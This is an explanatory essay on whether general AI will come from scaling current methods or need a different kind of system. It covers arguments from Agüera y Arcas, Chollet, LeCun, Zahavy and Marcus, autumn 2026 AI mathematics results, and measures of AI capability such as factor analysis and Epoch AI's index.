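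In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig rely most on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from the user's instructions or a few examples, without further training. One of their examples is a request for "equiantonyms", an invented term for opposites with the same number of letters. Earlier systems could do only the tasks their engineers had planned for, whereas these models could attempt anything a user could describe. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare the models of 2023 to ENIAC, a slow and unreliable computer from 1945. It could be programmed for almost any calculation, so it was general in the same way as the far better computers that followed.

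Critics often object that a neural network trained on text lacks something essential, such as explicit symbols and logic. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reply that if critics mean an AGI must be built a certain way, a good test of what a system can do should be enough to decide whether it is an AGI. If they mean the method won't work, a system that passes the test refutes them.

That seems fair, but the argument then depends entirely on the test. They say the models are competent at almost any information task that people can do, provided the task and its answer can be put in natural language and performance is measurable. Those conditions exclude a lot of ordinary work, such as getting to know a client over several years. The comparison with ENIAC also holds only if the models' flaws are like slowness, which engineers can fix without changing the basic design. More speed would not have turned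 the Differential Analyzer, one of ENIAC's more specialised predecessors, into a general-purpose computer.

### The claim that AI is already at human level

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger version of this case. *Nature* published it in February 2026 as an invited comment rather than a research paper, written by a philosopher, a machine-learning researcher, a linguist and a cognitive scientist. According to Johnson, who wrote the University of California's account of the essay, the four look for increasingly demanding evidence instead of one decisive test. The first tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the second includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They judge that the leading models have reached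 the first two, and say that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

Much of the essay argues that a machine doesn't have to be free of error or good at everything to have general intelligence, since no person is. It answers the objection that language models need far more examples than children do by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. This answer works if AGI is defined by present skill, but not under ARC Prize's definition.

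Philosophers raised other objections in comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Tim Maudlin argued that a look-up table with a stored answer for every possible input could pass any typed test without being intelligent. We infer intelligence from other people's behaviour partly because we know they are built like us. Daniel Story pointed out that the essay starts from a definition based on the cognitive tasks humans can do, and later treats it as bias to require human abilities that involve a body.

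Maudlin's objection matters a lot if the question is whether the models are really intelligent. It matters less if AGI is defined by what a system can do, although it is a reminder that good answers on a test may not carry over to other situations. Marcus and two colleagues make that complaint directly in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, arguing that to claim AGI has arrived is to confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world.

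### The comparison with animal minds

If evolution produced human intelligence by enlarging an existing kind of brain, that would be a precedent for getting AGI by scaling. Charles Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals is "one of degree and not of kind". Agüera y Arcas and Norvig suggest in passing that the apparent gap between humans and other apes may be an illusion. Agüera y Arcas's 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?* goes further. According to an interview published by MIT's Poggio Lab, the book treats intelligence as prediction, continuous from the first self-replicating molecules to modern AI.

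Neuroscience offers some support for this view. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), Suzana Herculano-Houzel reported that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly what one would expect of a primate brain its size, so in that respect it is an ordinary primate brain, scaled up. But she found that design affects how well a brain scales. Rodents' neurons get larger as their brains grow, so a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms. The human brain shows that scaling can work for a suitable design, but not whether today's language models have one.

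In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli accept that human minds evolved from animal ones but argue, against Darwin, that the two now differ in kind. Many animals can learn that two objects look alike. In the researchers' view, only humans can reason about relations between relations, such as that a glove is to a hand as a sock is to a foot. They also think only humans explain events by causes and beliefs that nobody can observe. Neuron counts can't settle this, because they don't show how the neurons are connected or what they compute. Even if the three are right about animals, evolution may have produced these abilities through a small change to a larger brain.

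### Which abilities, and when?

The weak point of the extension view is that a falling error curve does not show which abilities will arrive, or when. In the multiplication example, a whole skill changed the average loss by less than 0.0005, so nobody could have predicted that skill from the curve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, made the same complaint about OpenAI's figures. Mowshowitz quotes his remark that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Researchers learned that a loss of 0.76 was enough for new mathematics only when a model with that loss produced some. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but his forecast is more about how large the change will be than which abilities will appear.

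Dates are also hard to predict, because scaling laws relate loss to computation and data, not time. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a loss of about 0.91, and OpenAI reached 0.76 in 2026. At the average rate that Cotra and Denain calculate for the years up to early 2026, that would have taken almost seven years, until around the beginning of 2030.

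## Why do others think general intelligence needs a different kind of system?

Most people who think general intelligence needs a different kind of system accept that AI keeps getting better. They doubt that the improvement will reach general intelligence, because they think current systems lack something that extending the same methods will not supply. They disagree about whether the missing piece is efficient learning, experience of the physical world, the ability to invent new concepts, or the ability to keep learning after training ends.

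### The first-step fallacy

One argument for caution does not depend on how any machine works. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, traced its history in 2012 and credited the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with the name. The first-step fallacy is to treat an early success as proof that the same route leads to the final goal. As an inference, it goes like this:

1. A method has achieved something that no earlier method could.
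2. General intelligence would include that achievement.
3. Therefore, further work on the method will produce general intelligence.

Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, because the method could still meet an obstacle it cannot overcome. Dreyfus compared the inference to assuming that someone climbing a hill will reach the sky if they keep going.

Bar-Hillel (1960) recalled that he was probably the only person in the world working on machine translation more than half-time in June 1952, when the first conference on the subject met at MIT. Researchers then solved many of the easier problems quickly and expected the rest to follow. He thought that fully automatic, high-quality translation was out of reach, and used the sentence "The box was in the pen" to show why. If the box is a child's toy box, a reader knows that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside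 a writing pen. The programs of the time had dictionaries and grammar but had no information about the sizes of boxes and pens. When Bar-Hillel put this to colleagues, they first asked why nobody could give the machine that knowledge. He dismissed the idea because the machine would need a universal encyclopedia.

He was right that the translation methods of 1960 would not overcome this obstacle, but wrong that a machine could not have the encyclopedic knowledge it needed. Today's language models translate the sentence easily because they have picked up the relevant facts, along with a great many others, from text. Developers achieved this by replacing the dictionaries and grammar rules of 1960 rather than extending them. Early success in translation was a poor guide to how far the older method could go, though the obstacle that stopped it did not stop its replacement.

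So what would distinguish a first step from real progress? A success supports a method only if it was more likely on the assumption that the method goes all the way than on the assumption that it stops short. If $G$ means that the method leads to the goal and $S$ is the success, then

$$\frac{P(G \mid S)}{P(\text{not } G \mid S)} = \frac{P(S \mid G)}{P(S \mid \text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)}$$

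Suppose someone gives current AI methods a 20% chance of reaching AGI. If both camps expected a particular success, it leaves the estimate at about 20%. If the success had a 50% chance under the extension view and only 10% under the different-kind view, it was five times as likely under the first, and the estimate rises to 56%. The most informative successes are therefore those that critics ruled out in advance, especially on tasks the developers did not train for. The scaling laws are better evidence than any single success because the methods had many chances to fail as computation grew. But these laws measure prediction, and the obstacle to AGI may lie elsewhere.

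Dreyfus drew a stronger conclusion, that there is no reason to think researchers are making progress towards AI, or even that AI is possible. That does not follow, because showing that an inference is bad does not show that its conclusion is false. Some of the obstacles he picked have also been overcome. He suggested that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong, but robots now play it against people. The MIT researcher Seymour Papert mocked the suggestion in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968).

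### Skill and the efficiency of learning it

The first-step fallacy leaves open whether there is an obstacle, but Ben Goertzel thinks there is one between narrow and broad systems. His "core AGI hypothesis", in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014), is that building a system with broad scope and strong ability to generalise is qualitatively different from building one with narrow scope and weak ability to generalise. If he is right, a better chess program is not a partial AGI in any useful sense.

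The hypothesis does not specify what the different design would be. Goertzel's survey of the field includes systems that reason with explicit symbols, systems whose intelligence is meant to emerge from many simple parts, and hybrids of the two. Without a further argument, the hypothesis also does not count against language models, because they are not narrow in the way a chess program is. Agüera y Arcas could accept the hypothesis and still argue that language models are already broad.

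François Chollet's theory, on which ARC Prize bases its definition of AGI, supplies a further argument. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he treats skill as the product of intelligence rather than intelligence itself. A factory and the cars it makes are different things, and by his account AI researchers have mostly been inspecting the cars. His measure of learning efficiency takes account of what a learner already knows as well as what it experiences. Leaving out some of the averaging, a learner's score on one task is

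$$\text{value of the skill} \times \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

and its intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. Chollet measures the three quantities in the fraction against the length of the shortest program that performs the task well enough:

- Priors are the share of that program that the learner already contains when it starts.
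- Experience is the relevant information, new to the learner, that it receives during training. Noise does not count. Repetition counts only if the learner failed to absorb the lesson the first time.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share that the learner still has to work out, given its starting knowledge and the simplest strategy that would have done perfectly in training. If the test holds no surprises, this is zero.

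Suppose two learners take up an unfamiliar card game. Both start with a slight knowledge of cards (priors of 0.1), and the test includes situations that did not come up in practice (a difficulty of 0.5). The first learner needs ten practice games, worth 0.4 units of experience. The second needs 60, worth 2.4 units, because it has to repeat the same lessons many times. They end up playing equally well, and the value of the skill is 1 for both. Here the score is skill times difficulty, divided by the sum of priors and experience, so the first learner scores 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 and the second scores 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.2. They would get equal results on an ordinary benchmark, but by Chollet's measure the first is five times as intelligent.

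The author of another program might write most of the winning strategy into it. Its priors would be 0.9, it would need 0.1 units of experience, and it would have little left to work out, say 0.05. It would play as well as the others but score 0.05.

Nobody can calculate these scores for a real system, because there is no general procedure for finding the shortest program that does a job. The ARC-AGI benchmarks are Chollet's practical substitute. He doesn't present the formula as the only correct definition, and he calls general intelligence a spectrum, so on his theory the gap between current AI and AGI is a matter of degree. He counts as a supporter of the different-kind view because he believes scaling up pretraining won't close that gap.

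François Chollet's evidence is that models grew enormously between 2019 and early 2025 but barely improved on his first benchmark, while systems that adapt as they work on a problem then did far better. He compares skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. His company, Ndea, is trying to build a system in which a neural network suggests promising pieces of a program and a search procedure assembles them to solve the problem at hand.

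Chollet's own definitions support a good reply to this, because they count only *relevant* prior knowledge against a learner. A language model that masters a new game in a few attempts should score high if the trillions of words it has read are not much help with that game. So the theory does not rule out language models in advance. Scale also seems to improve learning efficiency somewhat, as Kaplan and colleagues found. A critic can answer that hardly any task is unfamiliar to a system that has read most of the internet. That is difficult to check when companies do not publish their training data.

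### What a child sees

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that the trouble is the data. He has repeated one calculation for years. The version in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report of November 30, uses these figures:

| | Amount | Size | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text for a large language model | 20–30 trillion tokens | 3 bytes each | 60–90 terabytes |
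| A child's vision by age four | 16,000 waking hours (57.6 million seconds) | 2 megabytes a second | 115 terabytes |

LeCun estimates that nearly all the publicly available text on the internet amounts to about 100 terabytes, and that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes alone. He concludes that training on text will never produce human-level AI, because text captures only a narrow and abstract part of what people know. LeCun's new company, AMI, raised a reported $1 billion to build "world models", AI that learns how the physical world behaves, much as a child or an animal does (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

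The arithmetic is correct, but bytes are a bad measure of what anyone learns. A baby who stares at the ceiling for a minute takes in 120 megabytes by this count, the equivalent of 40 million words. Most of what reaches the eye is nearly identical to what reached it a moment earlier. Chollet's definition of experience, which counts only relevant and new information, would shrink the child's total enormously. It would also shrink the text total, because the internet is repetitive, but probably by much less. LeCun's defenders can point out that the retina discards a lot before anything reaches the optic nerve, so the 2 megabytes a second are already compressed. This partly answers the objection, but it doesn't explain how people blind from birth, who receive almost none of those 115 terabytes, grow up with general intelligence. They do have touch, hearing and the ability to move around and try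 things, and perhaps general intelligence depends on these rather than on the amount of data.

The calculation is also in tension with another popular argument for the different-kind view, that children learn from far less data than language models do. If a child's brain receives as much data as the largest models, it may be no more efficient than they are. Children could need few *words* and still receive a great deal of other data, but then comparing word counts would no longer show that their brains learn better.

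A more practical objection is that companies now train their models on images, audio and video as well as text. Even if LeCun is right that text alone is not enough, current methods may still succeed, because they are easy to extend to video. To show that they will fail, he needs to show that they do not learn physics from video either. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that video generators show an apple falling because unsupported objects usually fall in their training data, not because they model gravity.

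### Can a machine that recombines also originate?

In *LLMs can't jump*, a paper mainly about scientific invention, Zahavy (2026) uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between three kinds of inference. Deduction derives what must follow from given premises. Induction infers a general rule from many cases. Abduction proposes an explanation for something surprising, as when a mechanic hears an odd noise and suspects a loose belt. Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the kind of abduction that produces a new scientific theory.

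His example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. In 1907 the data gave little reason to doubt Newton's theory of gravity. Experiments had confirmed one of its central facts, that all bodies fall at the same rate, to about one part in a billion. The only known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet. A program that looks for a better fit to observations would have had almost nothing to improve. Einstein instead imagined a man falling from a roof, who would not feel his own weight. He also imagined a physicist in a box accelerating through empty space, who would see dropped objects "fall" to the floor. He guessed that gravity and acceleration are locally the same and spent eight years turning the guess into equations.

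Zahavy accepts that a current model could plausibly derive those equations from Einstein's assumptions, and might even detect by itself that Newton's physics and the theory of electromagnetism conflict. But he thinks it could not come up with the assumptions, because Einstein got them by mentally simulating bodily sensations. His remedy, similar to LeCun's, is to give AI an interactive simulated world where it can cut the lift cable and see what happens.

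Several replies reject the role Zahavy gives to the body. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) argues that his explanation does not fit Max Planck's 1900 proposal that energy comes in discrete amounts, which was as radical as Einstein's. *Abduction Without a Body?* (2026) argues that if Zahavy means the reasoner must be in continuous contact with the physical world, a single counterexample is enough to refute him. If he means only that scientific concepts originally come from people with bodies, language models already learn from what those people wrote. Other critics doubt that the "jump" is a single ability. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) describes a proposal by Saldaña-Ulloa that the hard part is retracting an axiom, which seems closer to what Einstein did when he gave up absolute time in 1905.

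If these critics are right, language models may not need a simulated body, but that doesn't show they can make an abductive jump. There is little evidence on whether they can. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) reports that laboratories have confirmed selected predictions from hypotheses generated by Co-Scientist, Google's AI system for researchers, and that the limit Zahavy describes is still under debate. A hypothesis that survives a laboratory test counts as an abduction, though a much smaller one than a new theory of gravity. A direct test would be to train a model only on text written before 1907 and see whether it arrives at Einstein's principle, but there may not be enough such text to train a strong model.

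AGI also may not require the jump, since hardly anyone in history has managed Einstein's kind of abduction. It would still have to include the mechanic's kind.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Many people claim, more broadly than Zahavy, that language models only recombine what people have written and never originate anything. In autumn 2026, AI systems proved a series of mathematical results that make this claim harder to defend.

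The most famous example is also the hardest to interpret. On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found a proof that a smooth outside force can make the equations produce infinite speeds, and a computer then checked the proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, as Live Science reported that month in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that what Buckmaster typed into its coding tool over the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

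If Buckmaster is right, people supplied the key idea and the agents did an immense amount of skilled work, which is roughly what the recombination claim predicts. If OpenAI is right, the agents found the method themselves. Outsiders can't easily tell which account is correct, so the proof is strong evidence of the agents' ability but only weak evidence of their originality. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge proved the harder version, which has no outside force, but they also relied heavily on AI, so even on their side of the dispute people don't deserve all the credit.

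Other results are more informative. In October OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that multiply very large numbers in slightly fewer than $n \log n$ steps, where $n$ is the number of digits. David Harvey, a mathematician who works on the problem, noted that experts had widely believed $n \log n$ was the best possible. A system that only echoed the literature would have been more likely to repeat that belief than to overturn it. The following month Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that the method's main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

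The proofs use known techniques in new arrangements, but so does most human mathematics, and general relativity uses geometry that Bernhard Riemann had worked out half a century earlier. Someone could still call all this recombination and deny that it is original, but by that standard very little is. The broad claim is false if a new arrangement of known parts counts as original.

The cases above do not refute Zahavy's narrower claim. He conceded theorem proving from the start and limited his proposal to the physical sciences. In every case, the question already existed and the rules for a correct answer were clear. None required a system to decide that a field's accepted premises were wrong and propose better ones.

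### Learning after training

Continual learning, perhaps the most concrete of the proposed missing parts, means acquiring knowledge and skills from experience without losing existing ones. People do this all the time, whereas a language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. The model can learn something within a conversation, but it won't retain it afterward unless the software running the model saves it. Developers can train the model again on new material, but this tends to overwrite old abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* lists continual learning and persistent memory among the abilities people most often cite as beyond the reach of scaling alone.

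The usual answer is to let the model keep notes. Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that preserved its reasoning, which shows that notes can help a lot on a single task, but they may not be enough for a job. Consider an office worker who forgets everything overnight but reads an excellent diary each morning. The worker would know every client's name and every past decision, and might do well for months. But a diary conveys facts better than skill, and by the fifth year reading it would take up most of the day. Longer contexts and better notes delay that problem, and regular retraining could turn the most useful notes into lasting ability. Continual learning will look like one more extension of current methods if companies get this to work cheaply. If forgetting remains hard to fix, it is the most likely reason that general intelligence would need a different kind of system.

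### What researchers thought in early 2025

Not long ago, most AI researchers thought general intelligence would need a different kind of system. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for AAAI (2025), a report on the future of the field. Of those who answered, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

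About two thirds of the 475 respondents worked in universities and just over half were in North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 19% came from companies. Academics may be less exposed than company researchers to the latest systems, though they have a smaller financial stake in the answer. The Decoder's headline is a bit narrower than the question, which covered all current approaches and not only language models.

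The survey's date is a bigger limitation than its sample. The panel behind the report worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and published in March 2025. The respondents had seen the first reasoning models but not the gold-medal performances at mathematical olympiads later that year or the results of 2026. Their answers are good evidence that informed people doubted scaling at the time, but only weak evidence of what they would say now.

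The question was also ambiguous, because in early 2025 it was already unclear whether training a model to reason at length counted as "scaling up current approaches" or as a new approach. A respondent who expected reasoning models to lead to AGI could reasonably have given either answer.

### Both sides claim the reasoning models

That ambiguity has grown, as the history of one argument shows. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long maintained that AI needs a neurosymbolic design, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In 2025 researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs from one peg to another. Marcus recounts in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that the models solved the puzzle with a few discs but failed with more. At the time, he described the result as devastating for language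 models in CACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, finds it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product, in this case another reasoning model, builds and manipulates symbolic models of its world. When Astra played the games in ARC-AGI-3, it kept compact notes in symbols. In one game, it recorded the current level, the direction a hub was facing, the lengths of several mechanisms and what each control did. Marcus adds that the key question is how robust this ability is. He also says that the benchmark results are not proof of AGI and that outsiders know little about how the system works.

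Chollet similarly described reasoning models in 2025 as a shift away from scaling towards systems that adapt to each new problem. People who hold the extension view say these models are still neural networks that produce one token at a time, with more reinforcement learning and more room to reason. They think Astra writes symbols because taking notes solved problems, and training rewarded whatever solved them. An older reply to Marcus, *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, supported this view by questioning whether modelling the world is an all-or-nothing ability. Small children do it patchily, and so do adults who are dreaming or not concentrating.

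Both readings can be largely correct because they answer different questions. Marcus has long said that general intelligence needs explicit symbolic models, and Astra's notes support him, provided the ability holds up outside games. He has also said that language models would not get there by more training of the usual kind. If nobody built a separate symbolic component into Astra, the notes are evidence against that second claim. OpenAI has not published enough detail for outsiders to be sure whether anyone did.

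The phrase "current methods" now covers more than it used to. In 2020 it meant larger networks and more text. By late 2026 it also covers reinforcement learning, long chains of reasoning, tools and saved notes. Neither view could be proved wrong if "current methods" included whatever companies do next, or if critics could reclassify each successful addition as the missing ingredient. A fair test requires naming that ingredient, and saying what would count as adding it, before the next model comes out.

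## Can AI capability be measured on a single scale?

Ranking AI by levels makes most sense if abilities rise together, so that a system ahead in one area is usually ahead in the others. If they don't, the ranking depends on how much weight each ability gets. Whether abilities rise together also matters to the view that AGI will be a different kind of system, because an ability that stays near zero while everything else improves is a good candidate for what current AI is missing.

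### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed one scale for every possible machine in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. Its score is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

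- $\pi$ is the agent, treated as a rule for choosing the next action from everything it has seen so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, such as a maze or a game, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

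Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. One agent earns rewards of 0.9, 0.2 and 0, and another earns 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9. The first scores 0.119 and the second 0.104, although the second looks more general. With equal weights, the second would score more than twice as high as the first.

The scale is continuous, and no score marks the point where an agent becomes general. Anyone using the formula to identify AGI would have to choose the cut-off themselves. Like the DeepMind levels, the score doesn't depend on how an agent works.

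Nobody can calculate this score or Chollet's, because there is no general procedure for finding the shortest program. The length of that program also depends on the programming language, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that practically any agent can come close to the maximum score if the language is suitably chosen. Majumdar argues that no measure of generality is independent of the mix of tasks, and this seems to hold even for a mix meant to include everything.

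### The AGI score

Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten abilities that people can test. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from over a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. The table shows the scores they gave GPT-4 and GPT-5, with an imaginary system added for comparison.

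| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Imaginary system |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 4 |
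| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **57** |

The total more than doubled between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but the gains were uneven. Reasoning gained seven points, and mathematics and hearing gained six each. Retrieval and speed did not improve, and storage stayed at zero. The storage tests include remembering the gist of a story and keeping to a user's corrections over time without a reminder.

Researchers call a pattern like GPT-5's a jagged profile, meaning that a system is superhuman in some areas and weak in others that people find easy. A single total hides these differences. The imaginary system also scores 57%, but it knows little and is poor at mathematics. It would remember what it was taught from one day to the next, though, and could slowly learn a job. GPT-5 could do calculus from the start, but it would need the same introduction to the job every day unless its harness saved notes.

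A different way of combining the ten scores would separate the two systems. One of Majumdar's alternatives to the average is the highest score that a system reaches on at least a chosen share of tasks. If each ability counts as one task and the share is 95%, a system must reach that score on all ten abilities, so the imaginary system gets 40% and GPT-5 gets zero. If the share is 90%, the lowest of the ten scores is ignored and GPT-5 gets 30%. Whether GPT-5 appears more than halfway to AGI or nowhere near it therefore depends partly on how much its weakest abilities affect the combined score.

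The AGI score also has a ceiling. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so a model that solves famous open problems would score no higher in that subject. This is reasonable for a definition of human-level AI, but the score leaves out much of what changed in 2026. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and its 57% is a poor guide to later models.

### How one factor can summarise many tests

Hendrycks and colleagues decided in advance to count each ability equally. Another approach is to look at the results first and see whether one number can summarise them.

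In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite different. He proposed that a general factor, which he called $g$, contributed to performance on all of them. The family of methods known as factor analysis grew out of this idea.

Suppose a hundred pupils sit five exams. If the results are unrelated, a pupil's French mark does not help predict their algebra mark, and all five marks are needed to describe their performance. If the pupils finish in nearly the same order in every exam, one number per pupil can predict all five marks fairly well. That number is the pupil's score on the general factor. The factor's share of the variance is the proportion of the differences in marks that it accounts for.

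The share depends on how strongly the tests correlate. A correlation of 0 means that two sets of results are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that they move in perfect step. In the simplest case, where every pair of $k$ tests has the same positive correlation $r$,

$$\text{share} = \frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

If every pair of five tests has a correlation of 0.5, a single score can explain 60% of the variance in the results. It can still explain 20% when the tests are unrelated, because it can always match one of the five exactly. For human test batteries, the share is typically 40–60%.

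### What the benchmark studies found

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) treated AI models as the pupils and benchmarks as the exams. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, although 58% of the possible scores were missing. Nineteen models had scores on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. Using principal component analysis, a method closely related to factor analysis, he found that one component explained 90% of the variance, far more than $g$ explains in people.

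The component ranks the models in a plausible order. On a scale from 0 for the weakest of the 19, Llama 2 70B Chat, to 100 for the strongest, o1-preview, GPT-4 scores 58 and GPT-4o scores 86. A second component explains only about 7% of the variance and separates school mathematics and programming from competition mathematics and advanced science.

An earlier study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, which Krakauer cites, had a much larger sample of 591 models and 12 benchmarks. Its general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, which is still strong, and the larger sample makes this figure the more reliable of the two.

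Krakauer's title refers to what happened when he divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis on four benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share explained by one component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

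In his interpretation, scaling alone improved every ability at once until early 2024. Reasoning models then improved most at tasks where a long search for the answer helps and less at tasks where broad recall helps, so a single number summarised the models less well.

That may be right, but the table is weak evidence for it, and Krakauer calls his conclusions provisional. With only four models, random scores on four benchmarks would produce a component that explains about 60% of the variance on average, because so few models can differ in only a few ways. With three models, the figure is about 70%, so the first and last rows are close to what chance would give. The middle two rows are stronger evidence, since random scores for seven or eight models would give less than 50%.

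The fall could also have occurred because the leading models were close to full marks on several of these benchmarks by late 2024. When all the models score over 90%, the remaining differences are mostly due to luck and badly worded questions, and these differences do not correlate from one benchmark to the next. The general factor would then weaken even if the models' abilities were as closely linked as before.

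### A shared ability or a shared cause?

A strong general factor does not show that models have a general faculty. In a group that includes toddlers, teenagers and adults, height, vocabulary and arithmetic skill correlate strongly because all three increase with age. Among adults alone, height and vocabulary are nearly unrelated. Krakauer's 19 models are similarly mixed, ranging from models that were poor at everything to later ones that were good at everything.

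For models, the equivalent of age is mostly computation and data. Companies train their models on overlapping text from the internet and adopt one another's improvements. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that, within a family of models built in the same way, the main components of benchmark performance rose steadily with the logarithm of the computation used in training. Companies also try to raise benchmark scores directly, so scores on unrelated tests can rise together because one team was working on all of them.

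Psychologists have had the same argument about human intelligence. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor appears whenever tests draw on overlapping samples of many small, independent abilities, even if no single faculty underlies them. Ilić and Gignac were similarly cautious about AI. They thought the benchmarks measured achievement, which resembles acquired knowledge, and they found little evidence that the models could reason about unfamiliar problems. The models they studied came before most reasoning models, so this second finding may be out of date.

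If a model's scores on five benchmarks predict its score on a sixth, a company can use the factor to choose a model without knowing what causes it. But such predictions are reliable only while developers keep building models in roughly the same way. If a company puts all its additional training into mathematics, the model's mathematics scores will rise, but its other scores may not. If the abilities depend on a shared faculty, some of the improvement should carry over to law and medicine. Experiments that train a model on one subject and test it on others are therefore better evidence of a shared faculty than correlations between benchmark scores.

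Factor analysis can also find a strong general factor when all the models share a serious weakness, a limitation that matters for AGI. It uses only differences between models, so a test on which every model scores zero contributes nothing. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories. A benchmark of that ability would not have distinguished them in Krakauer's analysis, and his 90% figure would have stayed as high.

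### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI uses one scale for a practical reason. Benchmarks go out of date within a few years, and hardly any model has taken all of them, so a raw average would compare different exams. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, Epoch AI's method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who answered different questions. In its simplest form, the expected score of a model with capability $C$ on a benchmark of difficulty $D$ is

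$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

where $a$ controls how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. If $D$ is 140 and $a$ is 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 should score 27% and one with a capability of 150 should score 73%. A computer finds the values of $C$, $D$ and $a$ that best fit all the known results. Two models that have no benchmark in common can then be compared through other models that took both sets.

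Epoch AI set the scale by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Over the period of its original analysis, the leading models improved each year by about as much as GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5. The scores for individual models are approximate. Epoch AI estimates Gemini 3 Pro's score at 154, for example, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4.

The index is built on the assumption that capability has one dimension, so it can't be evidence for that assumption. The formula implies that a model with a higher $C$ should do better on every benchmark, but real models depart from this pattern in consistent ways. In a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, Greg Burnham found a second dimension that he called "Claudiness", because Anthropic's Claude models had the most of it. Models high in Claudiness were good at acting as agents but relatively weak at mathematics and at tasks with images.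 The model with the highest index could therefore have been a poor choice for a buyer who wanted an agent.

### Could one number limit AI?

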